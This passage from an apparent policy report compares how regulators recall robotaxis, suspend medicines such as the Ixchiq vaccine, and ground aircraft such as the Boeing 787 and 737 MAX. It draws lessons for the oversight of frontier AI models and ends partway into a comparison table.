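California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways days before the November recalls, Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. The department said three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. It called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The ban took effect without waiting for a repair, whereas a recall normally depends on the company having one to offer.

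### Waiting for failures

The main advantage of a defect recall is that nobody has to foresee the danger, such as a robotaxi ignoring a school bus, and write a rule against it. In the vehicle cases, the government also didn't have to explain why a part failed. The company usually pays for the repair.

The main weakness of recalls is that the evidence tends to come from products already in use. GM introduced its three-piece wheel in the autumn of 1959, the government began investigating in 1968, and the two sides were still in court in 1975. Peloton had been selling its treadmill for two and a half years before the recall. A consumer product can legally be defective before anyone is hurt, as when a power tool has inadequate safety warnings, but regulators often learn of unexpected dangers from accident reports and complaints.

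The Waymo recalls are more encouraging on this point. They followed failures on the road, but neither the school-bus recall nor the closed-lane recall followed a reported collision. Waymo filed them voluntarily, so no court had to decide whether 11 wrong turns were a "significant number".

That number may matter less for software than for wheels. When a few hundred wheels break, someone still has to work out whether the others are weak. But robotaxis running the same software are likely to share its flaws, so one failure that engineers can reproduce on a test track may reveal more about the fleet than a hundred accident reports. It is unclear whether failures in testing count under the Wheels test, since the court was concerned with how vehicles perform in ordinary use. A regulator relying on tests would probably have to show that the same failures would occur in ordinary use.

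## Suspending or withdrawing an approved medicine

Companies must test a medicine on people to get a licence to sell it, which means medicines regulators don't have to wait as long as vehicle regulators for evidence of harm. But trials miss rare harms, so an approval is never final, even if the company makes each dose exactly as the licence describes.

### Why approval is provisional

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000 and the company tests it on 3,000 people. The chance that none of them develops liver failure is 0.9999 to the power of 3,000, or about 74%, so the trial has only about a 26% chance of producing even one case. For a 95% chance, the company would need about 30,000 participants. If a million people take the drug after approval, about 100 will suffer liver failure.

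A single case of an illness in a trial may not reveal much, since participants also fall ill for unrelated reasons. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases shows only that the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

Valneva's chikungunya vaccine, Ixchiq, had trials of about this size. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne disease that causes fever and joint pain, sometimes for months, and occasionally kills. Ixchiq contains a live, weakened form of the virus. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2025), regulators had safety data on 3,610 vaccinated adults when they approved it in the EU, but only 346 were 65 or older. By August 2025, doctors and others had reported serious illness after about 1 in 738 vaccinations in that age group. If that was the true rate, a group of 346 had only a 37% chance of including at least one case. Twelve of the older participants (about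 3.5%) had a serious medical event of some kind during the trials, so one more would have been easy to miss.

The benefit was also uncertain, because Valneva had not tested whether vaccinated people caught chikungunya less often. Regulators accepted that it could not realistically do so, since outbreaks are short and unpredictable. The company measured antibodies instead, and in the main trial 98.9% of the people tested reached a level that regulators considered reasonably likely to protect them. The US and the EU approved the vaccine on that basis and required further studies.

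### From a safety signal to an EU decision

*Directive 2001/83/EC* (2012) requires every company with an approved medicine to have a qualified person permanently responsible for monitoring the medicine's safety. The company must also check incoming data for new risks and for changes in the balance between benefit and risk.

A safety signal triggers an assessment, even though it is well short of proof. EMA's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC)* (2026) defines a signal as information that suggests a new, potentially causal link between a medicine and an adverse event, or a new aspect of a known link, and that warrants further investigation. Signals may come from doctors' reports, clinical studies or the scientific literature.

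EMA's safety committee, the PRAC, assesses the signal. If the danger may call for a change to the licence, a medicine like Ixchiq, which the European Commission licenses for the whole EU, goes through these steps:

1. The Commission asks the PRAC whether to maintain, vary, suspend or revoke the authorisation.

2. The PRAC may recommend a temporary restriction straight away, which the Commission can make binding.

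3. The PRAC reviews all the evidence and makes its recommendation.

4. EMA's committee for human medicines, the CHMP, adopts an opinion.

5. The Commission issues a decision that binds every member state.

Many older medicines have national licences instead. An urgent EU procedure covers these if more than one member state has authorised the medicine, and the PRAC also does that assessment. A country that can't wait for the final decision may suspend the medicine on its own territory until then, but it must inform the Commission. Either way, the review can end in a common result for the whole EU, which R33 doesn't guarantee for a compliant heater.

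Under Article 116 of the directive, the authority must act if a medicine has an unfavourable risk-benefit balance, is harmful, doesn't work or differs in composition from what the company declared. Only the last ground requires a discrepancy between the product and its paperwork. The authority may also act if the company has not met a condition of the licence, such as completing a study. The directive's phrase "if the view is taken" gives the authority broad discretion, although in the Artegodan case, about slimming drugs, an EU court held that an authority needed new evidence to change its assessment.

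The EU's reform of its medicines laws has not yet changed any of this. Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) reported in May that the compromise text, a new directive and a new regulation, was still provisional. Formal adoption was expected by the end of the year, and many of the new rules would apply only after another 24 months. An authority suspending a medicine under the current directive will therefore probably rely on Article 116 until late 2028.

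### Withdrawal and suspension in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can withdraw a drug's approval under section 355(e) of title 21 of the US Code. It can do so if experience or tests show that the drug is unsafe, if there is no longer substantial evidence that it works, or if the application contained an important false statement. It can also withdraw approval if new evidence, taken together with the old, means that the drug has not been shown to be safe. This last ground is the easiest for the agency because doubt about safety counts against the company.

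Before withdrawing a drug's approval, the FDA must offer the company a hearing, and the company may keep selling the drug in the meantime, as Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025) points out. The process can take years. The FDA withdrew approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2023, four years after a large trial failed to show that it worked.

The same section also lets the health secretary suspend an approval immediately, and offer an expedited hearing afterwards, if the secretary finds "an imminent hazard to the public health". The secretary has to make this decision personally.

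The best-known use, and apparently the only one against a drug, was in 1977. Phenformin, a diabetes pill, could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. The FDA had already started the ordinary withdrawal procedure when Joseph Califano, the health secretary, decided in July that patients could not wait for it to finish. He still allowed about 90 days before sales had to end so that doctors could move patients to other treatments, since stopping a medicine overnight can be dangerous for people who depend on it.

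An FDA regulation defines an imminent hazard as a significant threat to health that needs immediate correction and should not continue while a hearing takes place. A threat can qualify before the final injury has happened. This makes the regulation a useful precedent for anyone who would have to act on test results, but phenformin illustrates it poorly because doctors had already reported many deaths by 1977.

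Between doing nothing and suspending a licence, the FDA has several intermediate tools:

- It can require a change to the label, for example a new warning or a narrower group of patients. The company gets time to respond and discuss the wording. For Ixchiq this took from 16 May to 6 August 2025.

- It can require studies after approval. One of the studies that Valneva owed was a randomised trial with at least 10,000 vaccinated people.

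- It can restrict distribution. Isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, is available only through a programme that registers doctors, pharmacies and patients, and requires pregnancy tests for patients who could become pregnant.

Vaccines and gene therapies have their own suspension rule, which is easier to use than the "imminent hazard" power. The FDA can suspend a licence if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a reason for revoking it exists, such as the product not being safe for all its intended uses, and that this endangers health. The head of the FDA's centre for these products can sign the order.

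### Ixchiq in the European Union

In early 2025 a large chikungunya outbreak hit La Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean. By 25 April it had caused more than 44,000 confirmed cases and at least nine deaths. France began vaccinating on 7 April, starting with people over 65 who had other illnesses, because the disease is most dangerous to them. Until then, mostly travellers had used the vaccine.

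On 28 April Valneva told EMA about two 84-year-old men with severe neurological complications, one of whom died. Laboratories found the vaccine strain of the virus in their bodies. EMA opened a signal procedure the next day, and on 7 May the PRAC recommended that nobody aged 65 or over should get the vaccine while it investigated.

EMA then knew of 17 serious cases worldwide, including two deaths, and acknowledged that it had not yet determined their cause. It said it was acting anyway because most of the cases were in older people and the trials had mainly involved younger ones. The restriction became binding on 16 May, 18 days after Valneva's report.

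The full review covered 28 serious cases, of which 22 (79%) were in people aged 65 or over. The French campaign's focus on older people explains some of this imbalance, but not all of it, because they had received only about 43% of the doses worldwide. Poorer health might explain much of the rest, as 26 of the 28 patients had at least one other illness.

It was harder to work out what the vaccine had caused. Of the three people who died, one had the vaccine strain in his blood and in the fluid around his brain. The other two died of pneumonia after inhaling food or fluid, and both had been ill before vaccination. In La Réunion, doctors also had to distinguish vaccine reactions from chikungunya itself, and they did not always run the test that could do so. The PRAC found a manufacturing fault unlikely. Valneva had checked its records and reported that all the batches met their specifications,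 so Ixchiq appears to have been compliant in the ordinary sense.

In July the PRAC recommended lifting the age restriction. Older people had the most to gain from a vaccine, and the danger seemed to depend more on medical history than on age alone. Doctors were to give the vaccine, at any age, only if there was a significant risk of infection and after weighing each person's risks and benefits. The Commission adopted this outcome on 12 September. The PRAC had rejected Valneva's calculation of the net benefit because of problems with its data and assumptions, and told the company to produce a better one within a year.

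### Ixchiq in the United States

The FDA at first took a similar course. On 9 May it joined the CDC in recommending a pause for people aged 60 or over. On 6 August it lifted the pause and approved a stricter label, which limited the vaccine to people at high risk of exposure and described it as not advisable for most American travellers. The American and European positions were then close for about two weeks.

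On 15 August, FDA staff searched the national database of vaccine reports again and found four new serious cases, all from abroad. On 21 August, the agency asked Valneva whether it would stop distribution voluntarily, and the company did not indicate that it would. The FDA suspended the licence by telephone the next day. It confirmed the suspension in a letter warning that further shipments could lead to criminal penalties (FDA, 2025).

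Vinay Prasad, the official who signed the letter, explained the decision in a memo. By then there were 32 serious cases, with 21 hospital stays and three deaths. One of the four new patients was a 55-year-old man whose only known illness was high blood pressure, and whose symptoms suggested meningitis or encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. He was the seventh patient under 65. Prasad argued in *Suspension of Biologics License 1909* that the man's case confirmed that the reaction could strike relatively healthy adults of any age and was hard to predict.

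This added little to the evidence. The man was recovering, and no test for the vaccine strain was reported for him or any of the other six younger patients. The FDA's decision probably depended more on how it weighed the evidence it already had.

The agency had modelled what would happen if 100,000 travellers got the vaccine before visiting an outbreak like the one in La Réunion. The last column below replaces the model's figures for serious reactions with rates calculated from the 32 reported cases and Valneva's estimate of doses given.

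| Age | Length of trip | Hospital stays prevented | Serious reactions, FDA model | Serious reactions, reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–64 | Up to 4 weeks | 7 | 485 | 21 |
| 65 and over | Up to 4 weeks | 37 | 250 | 136 |
| 12–64 | 6 months | 41 | 485 | 21 |
| 65 and over | 6 months | 220 | 250 | 136 |

With the FDA's figures, the vaccine does more harm than good in every row. With the reported rates, the harm still exceeds the benefit for short trips, but the benefit is greater for six-month stays in both age groups. The reported rates are probably too low, because doctors and patients don't report every reaction. But the model gives a higher rate of harm in younger people, while the reports show a lower one. The comparison is also rough, because not every serious reaction leads to a hospital stay.

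The model used an effectiveness of 97% for Ixchiq, which favored the vaccine and which nobody had shown. When the FDA assumed effectiveness between 25% and 90%, it found that the vaccine was generally likely to do more harm than good, even in a year-long epidemic.

The two regulators reviewed nearly the same cases. Much of their disagreement came from who would use the vaccine. The FDA considered travellers, who can cancel a trip or pack insect repellent, while the EU had to consider people living through an epidemic. They also treated the missing proof of benefit differently. EMA accepted the antibody results as a reason to expect some protection, whereas Prasad stressed that the true effectiveness might be "even nil". Politics may also have played a part. Epstein Becker Green's *FDA Vaccine Suspensions* described the decision as part of a wider shift in American vaccine policy.

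### What happened to Ixchiq afterwards

The FDA had said it would also seek to withdraw the approval, but it never had to finish that process. Valneva (2026) announced in January that the company had given up its American application while still waiting for an answer to its formal response to the suspension. Ten days later the FDA revoked the licence at the company's request. FDA's *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation/Release of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitment* (2026) also released Valneva from all the studies it was still required to complete, including the one with 10,000 people.

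In February 2026 the British regulator, the MHRA, limited the vaccine to people aged 18 to 59 and excluded anyone with high blood pressure, heart disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease (MHRA, 2026). By October it had revoked the licence. Valneva (2026) said the MHRA had relied on safety data that were already known. The company disagreed with the decision but did not appeal, because it was selling very little in Britain.

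The EU kept the vaccine but narrowed its use further. In June 2026 the CHMP recommended limiting it to people at high risk of infection, according to EMA's *Summary of opinion (post authorisation)* (2026). This restriction is close to the label the FDA had approved and then abandoned the previous August.

Valneva also reported in October that a pilot programme in Brazil had vaccinated more than 61,000 people aged 18 to 59 without revealing any new safety problem. That is reassuring about younger adults, though some of them may still have had serious reactions of a known kind. By then, the programme had vaccinated more people than had received Ixchiq worldwide when the FDA suspended it.

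### Stopping sales by request

The FDA asked Valneva to stop before ordering it to, and such a request is often enough. In July 2025 the agency wanted to halt Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that gradually destroys the muscles. Three people had died, apparently of liver failure, after receiving Elevidys or an experimental therapy that used the same type of virus to carry genes into the body.

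Sarepta had already stopped shipping to patients who could no longer walk. On 18 July the FDA asked it to stop all shipments, and announced the same day that the company had "refused to do so." According to CGTLive (2025), Sarepta argued that there was no new or changed safety signal in patients who could still walk.

The FDA also pressured Sarepta by putting its trials for another muscle disease on hold and revoking a designation that could have eased the approval of related therapies. A company with more products in development will need the regulator's goodwill for years. On 21 July Sarepta agreed to pause all US shipments of Elevidys from the end of the next day. Its chief executive, Doug Ingram, said it was important to keep a "positive working relationship" with the FDA (Beaney, 2025, *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure*).

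The full pause lasted about a week. The FDA had also been investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil, and concluded that Elevidys had not caused it. On the FDA's recommendation, Sarepta then resumed shipments for patients who could walk but kept the hold for those who could not, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025).

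A request is quick, easy to reverse, and doesn't require the FDA to meet a legal test or hold a hearing, but this also means that nobody checks whether the evidence was good enough. Formal suspensions are rare, so counting them would greatly understate how often the FDA gets a product off the market. Requests probably work largely because an order could follow, as it did for Valneva one day after the company failed to agree.

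### What other regulators could borrow

Weighing benefit against risk may be the most useful idea in medicines law. It lets an authority restrict a product without calling it defective, and allow it for one group but not another. Ixchiq's risks and benefits both fell mostly on the person vaccinated, so regulators could leave part of the decision to patients and their doctors. With a frontier model, one person may get the benefit while a stranger suffers the harm, for example when someone uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, so an authority would have to add up benefits and harms across society. The Ixchiq figures show how much such a sum can depend on its assumptions, even when regulators can count doses and hospital stays.

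Compulsory reporting should be easier to transfer to AI models. EMA acted on Ixchiq within days because Valneva had to report what it learned. EMA's main difficulty was that it didn't know how many people of each sex, or with each illness, had received the vaccine, so it couldn't calculate the risk for each group. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can keep much better records of use. It would still miss some of the worst cases, because people who misuse a model have no reason to report it, and if they can download the model, they can run it where the provider can't monitor them.

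A company may have a duty to keep studying a product after approval, but restricting the product can stop the research that would show whether the restriction was justified. The EU's age limit slowed recruitment for a French study of how well Ixchiq worked, and the duties attached to the American licence ended when the licence did. This should be less of a problem for AI models, since researchers can keep testing a model in a laboratory after the public has lost access. But the law would have to keep the provider's duty to test separate from its permission to sell.

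All three tools work better when the provider needs a licence. Valneva needed one, so regulators could count its missing studies against it. If a provider needs no licence, the authority has to fill the gaps in the evidence itself before it can act.

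## Grounding or restricting a certified aircraft

The maker of a new airliner, like the maker of a new medicine, has to show that its product should be approved, but trials alone can't show this. Serious failures in airliners are so rare that even thousands of test flights would probably reveal none. The authority therefore approves an aircraft partly on engineers' predictions, and it needs a way to act quickly when a prediction turns out to be wrong.

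### How an authority approves a design

A type certificate is the approval of an aircraft design, and it covers every aircraft the company builds to that design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues them in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues them in the EU. Boeing applied for a certificate for its 787 in March 2003 and received it in August 2011, according to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates American air accidents but doesn't regulate aircraft.

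Some of the safety targets are probabilities. A failure that could destroy the aircraft and kill many people should have a probability below 1 in 1 billion per flight hour. The limit is 1 in 10 million for a failure that could seriously injure or kill a few people. A company can't fly a billion test hours, so it lists the failures it can think of, estimates how likely each one is and sends the analysis to the FAA. The FAA authorises engineers at the company to do much of the checking, but only the FAA can issue the certificate.

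Section 21.16 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the FAA to prescribe "special conditions" if its rules are inadequate for a design because of a "novel or unusual design feature". These are extra rules for that design, and they must make it as safe as the existing rules make ordinary aircraft. A special condition is still a written requirement, so it helps only if somebody notices the new feature and works out what could go wrong with it.

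Section 21.21 is broader. Even if a design meets every rule and special condition, the FAA may approve it only after finding that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. This resembles the general safety duty in consumer law, but the FAA must make the judgment before the aircraft goes into use, when it knows least about the aircraft.

### Airworthiness directives

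Once an aircraft is in service, the FAA's main tool is the airworthiness directive, a legally enforceable rule about an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. According to eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, part of a continuously updated online version of the federal rules, the FAA issues a directive under section 39.5 when it makes two findings:

1. An unsafe condition exists in the product.

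2. Other products built to the same design probably have the condition too, or will develop it.

Neither finding depends on whether the aircraft complies with the rules. The second excludes one-off problems, such as a mechanic's mistake on a single aircraft. If the flaw is in the approved design, the second finding follows almost automatically.

A directive can require inspections or repairs, or limit how crews operate the aircraft. It binds whoever operates the aircraft, whereas an American vehicle recall binds the manufacturer. Each flight without the required work is a separate violation, and an owner who has modified the aircraft must still comply.

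An airline may propose another way to address the danger, called an alternative method of compliance, and use it once the responsible FAA manager agrees that it is safe enough. The FAA may also let an airline fly a grounded aircraft to a repair facility. These exceptions let the FAA write a strict directive without foreseeing every airline's circumstances.

The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive and invites comments. If the danger is urgent, it can skip this step and send an emergency directive to the owners and operators it knows of, who must obey at once. It publishes the directive later to bind everyone else. Companies can challenge directives in court.

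Point 21.A.3B of the EU's certification rules gives EASA its power, subject to almost the same two-part test. When both parts are met, the holder of the design approval must propose a remedy for EASA to approve.

Each authority's orders cover only the flights under its jurisdiction. Other authorities usually follow the one in the country responsible for the design, because it knows the aircraft best. For Boeing's aircraft, that is the FAA.

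### The Boeing 787 battery

Boeing chose lithium-ion batteries for the 787, which it expected to be the first large airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. The FAA concluded in 2006 and 2007 that its battery rules, written for older technologies, were inadequate. Makers of phones and electric cars had already seen lithium-ion batteries overheat. In the worst case, called thermal runaway, a cell generates heat faster than it can lose it, and may cause the cells next to it to do the same.

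The FAA wrote nine special conditions for the battery four years before it approved the aircraft. The second required a design that would "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure", so the FAA had already foreseen the danger.

Boeing predicted that a battery cell would vent (burst open and release gas or fluid) about once in 10 million flight hours. It relied on data from the battery's maker, GS Yuasa, which knew of no failures among about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use. This record could be good evidence for the prediction. If each cell had run for two years, the total would be about 245 million hours. With no failures in that time, the true rate would probably be below 3 in 245 million hours per cell, or about 1 in 10 million hours for a battery of eight cells.

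The calculation holds only if cells in an aircraft fail as rarely as cells in a factory. The NTSB found no documented comparison of the two environments, although only the aircraft cells would repeatedly change altitude.

Boeing also assumed, based on a single test in 2006, that one failing cell would not set off its neighbours. In that test, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a development battery. The cell smoked and the cells beside it warmed up but did not vent. However, the test battery had no earth wire, unlike the one on the aircraft. When Japanese investigators repeated the test after the incidents, the failure spread only when the wire was attached, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014).

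On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston airport. The passengers had already left, and one firefighter had minor injuries. Nine days later, the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan. The pilots made an emergency landing, and four of the 137 people on board suffered minor injuries on the evacuation slides.

The world's 787s had flown fewer than 52,000 hours by then. If Boeing's prediction was right, the expected number of events was 52,000 / 10,000,000, or 0.0052. Treating the events as independent, the chance of at least two was:

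1 − e^(−0.0052) × (1 + 0.0052) ≈ 0.0000135

That is about 1 in 74,000. If the prediction applied separately to each of the aircraft's two batteries of this model, the chance would be about 1 in 19,000, which is still too low to make the prediction plausible. The observed rate was one event per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the prediction.

The first event, the Boston fire, had a chance of about 1 in 190. An authority that monitors thousands of parts should expect a few events that unlikely, so the fire was a reason to investigate but not proof that the prediction was wrong. After the second event, bad luck was a very poor explanation.

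### Grounding the 787

Four days after the Boston fire, the FAA announced a review of the 787's critical systems but let the aircraft keep flying. On 16 January, after the second event, it issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to modify the battery system, or take other action, "before further flight", using an FAA-approved method. No approved method existed yet, so the directive grounded the aircraft.

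The directive applied directly to only six aircraft, all operated by one US airline. Japan Airlines and All Nippon Airways had already stopped flying their 787s that day, and Japan's regulator issued a matching directive the next day. Other countries also halted 787 flights.

In February the head of the NTSB, Deborah Hersman, said the assumptions behind the battery's certification "must be reconsidered", according to AIN's *U.S. Authorities Find 787's Certification Assumptions Unsound* (2013). The FAA approved Boeing's plan for testing a redesign on 12 March and the redesign itself on 19 April. A new directive took effect on 26 April, 100 days after the grounding began, and let airlines fly the 787 again once they had installed the redesign.

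Investigators attributed both battery failures to a short circuit inside a cell, though only the Boston one had led to a fire. The Japan Transport Safety Board could not establish what caused the short circuit in Japan, and the FAA acted without waiting for an answer. Boeing insulated the cells from one another, changed the charger and put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure that vents smoke outside the aircraft. Another battery overheated at Tokyo's Narita airport in January 2014, bringing the total to three events in under 250,000 flight hours. That was still about 120 times the predicted rate, but with the redesign, safety no longer depended on failures being as rare as predicted.

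The 787 is an imperfect example of a compliant product. The FAA had accepted that the battery met all nine special conditions, but the NTSB later found that the agency had approved Boeing's plan without the details needed to show compliance. A battery that went into thermal runaway had also arguably breached the second condition. The FAA could ground the aircraft without deciding whether the battery complied, because an unsafe condition was sufficient grounds.

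### The first 737 MAX crash

The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS. When the nose pointed too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the nose's angle to the air. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's approval.

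On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS pushed it down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to raise it.

The FAA assessed the risk on 5 November and decided it had to act urgently, by its own account (FAA, 2020). Two days later it issued an emergency directive that let the aircraft keep flying. Pilots who noticed the stabiliser moving by itself, along with any of nine other signs, had to follow an existing procedure for a "runaway stabiliser". The FAA described this as an interim measure while Boeing changed the software.

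The directive didn't mention MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) recounts that FAA staff had included the name in a draft and then removed it. The FAA argued that an unfamiliar name could confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the omission left pilots with a poor understanding of what the aircraft was doing, and that an MCAS failure gave different cues from the runaway stabiliser they had trained for. Most pilots first learned that MCAS existed on 10 November, when Boeing described it in a message to airlines.

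### An estimate of 15 more crashes

In December the FAA calculated what the flaw might do over the life of the fleet. National Academies' *Overview of TARAM* (2022) explains the method, known as the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology:

Fleet risk = expected number of failures × chance that a failure leads to an accident × severity

For risk over the life of a fleet, severity is roughly the share of exposed people who would die, so the result is a number of fatal accidents. A figure above 0.02 requires at least a directive, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA calculated 15.4 for the MAX.

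The FAA assumed that Boeing would eventually have 4,800 of the aircraft in service and that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly to the fault. These figures imply roughly 1,500 sensor failures of this kind over the life of the fleet. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that the estimate assumed a fleet life of 30 years, projected more than 2,900 deaths and already allowed for the November directive. But Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gave a fleet life of about 45 years and described the estimate as the risk if nobody made improvements after the Lion Air crash.

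The estimate is a weaker case for grounding than it sounds, because the FAA was deciding only about the months before Boeing finished the new software, which it expected by July 2019. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, they would fly 144,000 aircraft-years in total, and the estimate would amount to one fatal accident per 9,400 aircraft-years. A fleet averaging 400 aircraft over the eight months to July would fly about 267 aircraft-years, so the chance of another fatal crash before the fix would be nearly 3%. If each aircraft flew for 45 years instead, the chance would be about 2%.

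An official could consider 3% tolerable for a few months, although few passengers would agree. The figure also depended heavily on the assumption about pilots. If one in ten failed to react properly, the figure would be closer to 25%.

Evidence available at the time gave reason to doubt the assumption. The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, and that crew recovered. So one of the two crews known to have faced the fault had lost control, though neither had the directive's instructions. Boeing also knew that one of its own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

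An agency spokesperson defended the decision, saying that an unsafe condition was "clear from the beginning" and that such analyses often overstate the danger, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that the method "takes something that’s really qualitative and makes it look quantitative." His criticism is fair, but an imprecise estimate can understate the danger as well as overstate it.

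### The second crash and the order of the groundings

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. There were then 387 of the aircraft in service with 59 airlines, and 74 of them belonged to American ones. Regulators did not wait for the FAA this time:

- **11 March:** China grounded the aircraft. The FAA told other authorities that it had no data on which to draw conclusions or act.

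- **12 March:** By the end of the day, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Oman and Singapore had grounded it too, and EASA had suspended flights across the EU. At 6:10 p.m. in Washington, the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, said that its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft."

- **13 March:** Canada acted, and the FAA followed at 3 p.m.

The FAA changed its position because of new evidence about the cause. Satellite data showed that the Ethiopian aircraft had climbed and dived much as the Lion Air one had. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were up, and MCAS works only with the flaps up. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, saw the two flight paths overlaid during a call with Boeing that morning. He told the committee that he went straight to Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet."

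The FAA barred flights with an emergency order of prohibition instead of a directive. The order did not specify a repair, because nobody knew yet what repair would be enough.

The FAA wanted data linking the two crashes before it acted. The other regulators had less data but decided that two similar crashes of a new aircraft in under five months were enough, and so accepted a greater chance of grounding a sound aircraft for a few days. The FAA had the least excuse for waiting, since it already knew of an unsafe condition and had estimated that the condition would cause more crashes.

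### Returning the MAX to service

The FAA kept the aircraft on the ground for 20 months, until 18 November 2020. More than 40 of its staff worked on the review full time, and the agency counted over 60,000 hours of work. It identified seven safety issues, and Boeing's main changes were to the software:

- MCAS now compares two sensors, so one faulty reading can't activate it.

- It activates only once each time the nose rises too high.

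- It can no longer move the stabiliser so far that the pilots can't control the aircraft with the control column.

Airlines also had to test the sensors before the aircraft flew again, and pilots got new procedures and training. Boeing's first plan had been much narrower and dealt mainly with when MCAS would activate and reset. In November 2018 a Boeing official had told pilots the fix might take about six weeks.

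The longer review found dangers that had played no part in the crashes. Boeing and the FAA discovered a rare failure in the flight control computer that would have required pilots to respond quickly, and Boeing added a monitor to stop it. Foreign authorities decided for themselves when to let the aircraft fly. EASA approved its return in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

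### Was the MAX compliant?

Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that it had found no breach of the rules in its work on MCAS. It admitted that it had not fully analysed certain sensor failures and had not redone its failure analysis after changing MCAS during flight tests, but it considered neither a violation. A draft FAA review in February 2019 also found no breach.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff wrote the report, largely accepted these findings but drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed".

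The aircraft probably did not meet every requirement. The FAA's draft review noted that some evidence of compliance was not in the documents where the certification plans said it would be. The committee itself concluded that MCAS did not meet Boeing's own design requirements. The FAA had also judged MCAS on incomplete information. Section 21.21 requires the FAA to find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe, and in hindsight that finding was wrong, even if all the narrower findings were correct.

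The MAX did breach at least one written rule. Boeing had placed bundles of electrical wires too close together in about a dozen places. A short circuit there could, in theory, have made a pilot lose control, but the wiring had nothing to do with either crash. An inspector checking the aircraft against the rules could therefore have found a violation and still missed the fatal flaw.

The dispute matters for assigning blame and reforming certification. It did not directly delay the grounding, since the FAA needed only to find an unsafe condition, but the finding of compliance may have reassured officials who were assessing the risk.

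### Why the power works, and why it came late

Aviation authorities can detect dangers early partly because manufacturers must tell the FAA about certain failures and defects, and airlines voluntarily share flight-recorder data and pilots' reports. The main American system for sharing safety information draws on 104 sources, according to the National Academies. It has gaps, including a lack of worldwide data, and requests for analysis can take months.

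The FAA can also turn incidents into rates, because it knows how many aircraft are in service and how much they fly. Two battery failures would have been hard to interpret without the figure of 52,000 flight hours. Providers of AI models could count users or requests, but request counts are less useful than flight hours for estimating danger, because most requests don't involve the capability in question.

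Aircraft of the same type share a design, so the authority can generalise from one to the rest. The same is true of robotaxis that share software, and it should be true of copies of an AI model. A grounding is also easy to enforce, because airlines need permission to operate and an airliner is harder to hide than a downloaded model.

The FAA let both Boeing fleets keep flying after the first event and grounded them after the second. The 787's second event came nine days after the first and caused four minor injuries. The MAX's came 132 days after the first and killed 157 people. The 787 decision was probably easier, because pilots had no procedure that would put out a battery fire and the order covered only six American aircraft. For the MAX, the FAA had a procedure that seemed adequate and a repair that seemed nearly ready.

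Under the FAA's rules, no level of calculated risk triggers a grounding, and only the agency's head can order one. The National Academies thought this discretion was right but stressed that senior officials must see and understand the risk estimates. Bahrami told the House committee that he didn't know the details of the MAX estimate, and the FAA would not tell the committee which FAA leaders had known about it. In February 2019, Bahrami and his colleagues were still describing the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off".

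## How much evidence an authority needs

In March 2019, aviation regulators disagreed for days about whether they knew enough from the same two crashes to ground the 737 MAX. Safety laws rarely set a numerical threshold for such decisions. They use phrases such as "unsafe condition" or "serious risk" and leave authorities and courts to decide how much proof each requires. They also allocate the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

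The table compares the main powers described so far with three from EU food and farming law, where courts have explained the thresholds in unusual detail.

| Power | Wording | Who must prove what | Must harm have occurred? | Does temporary action need less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
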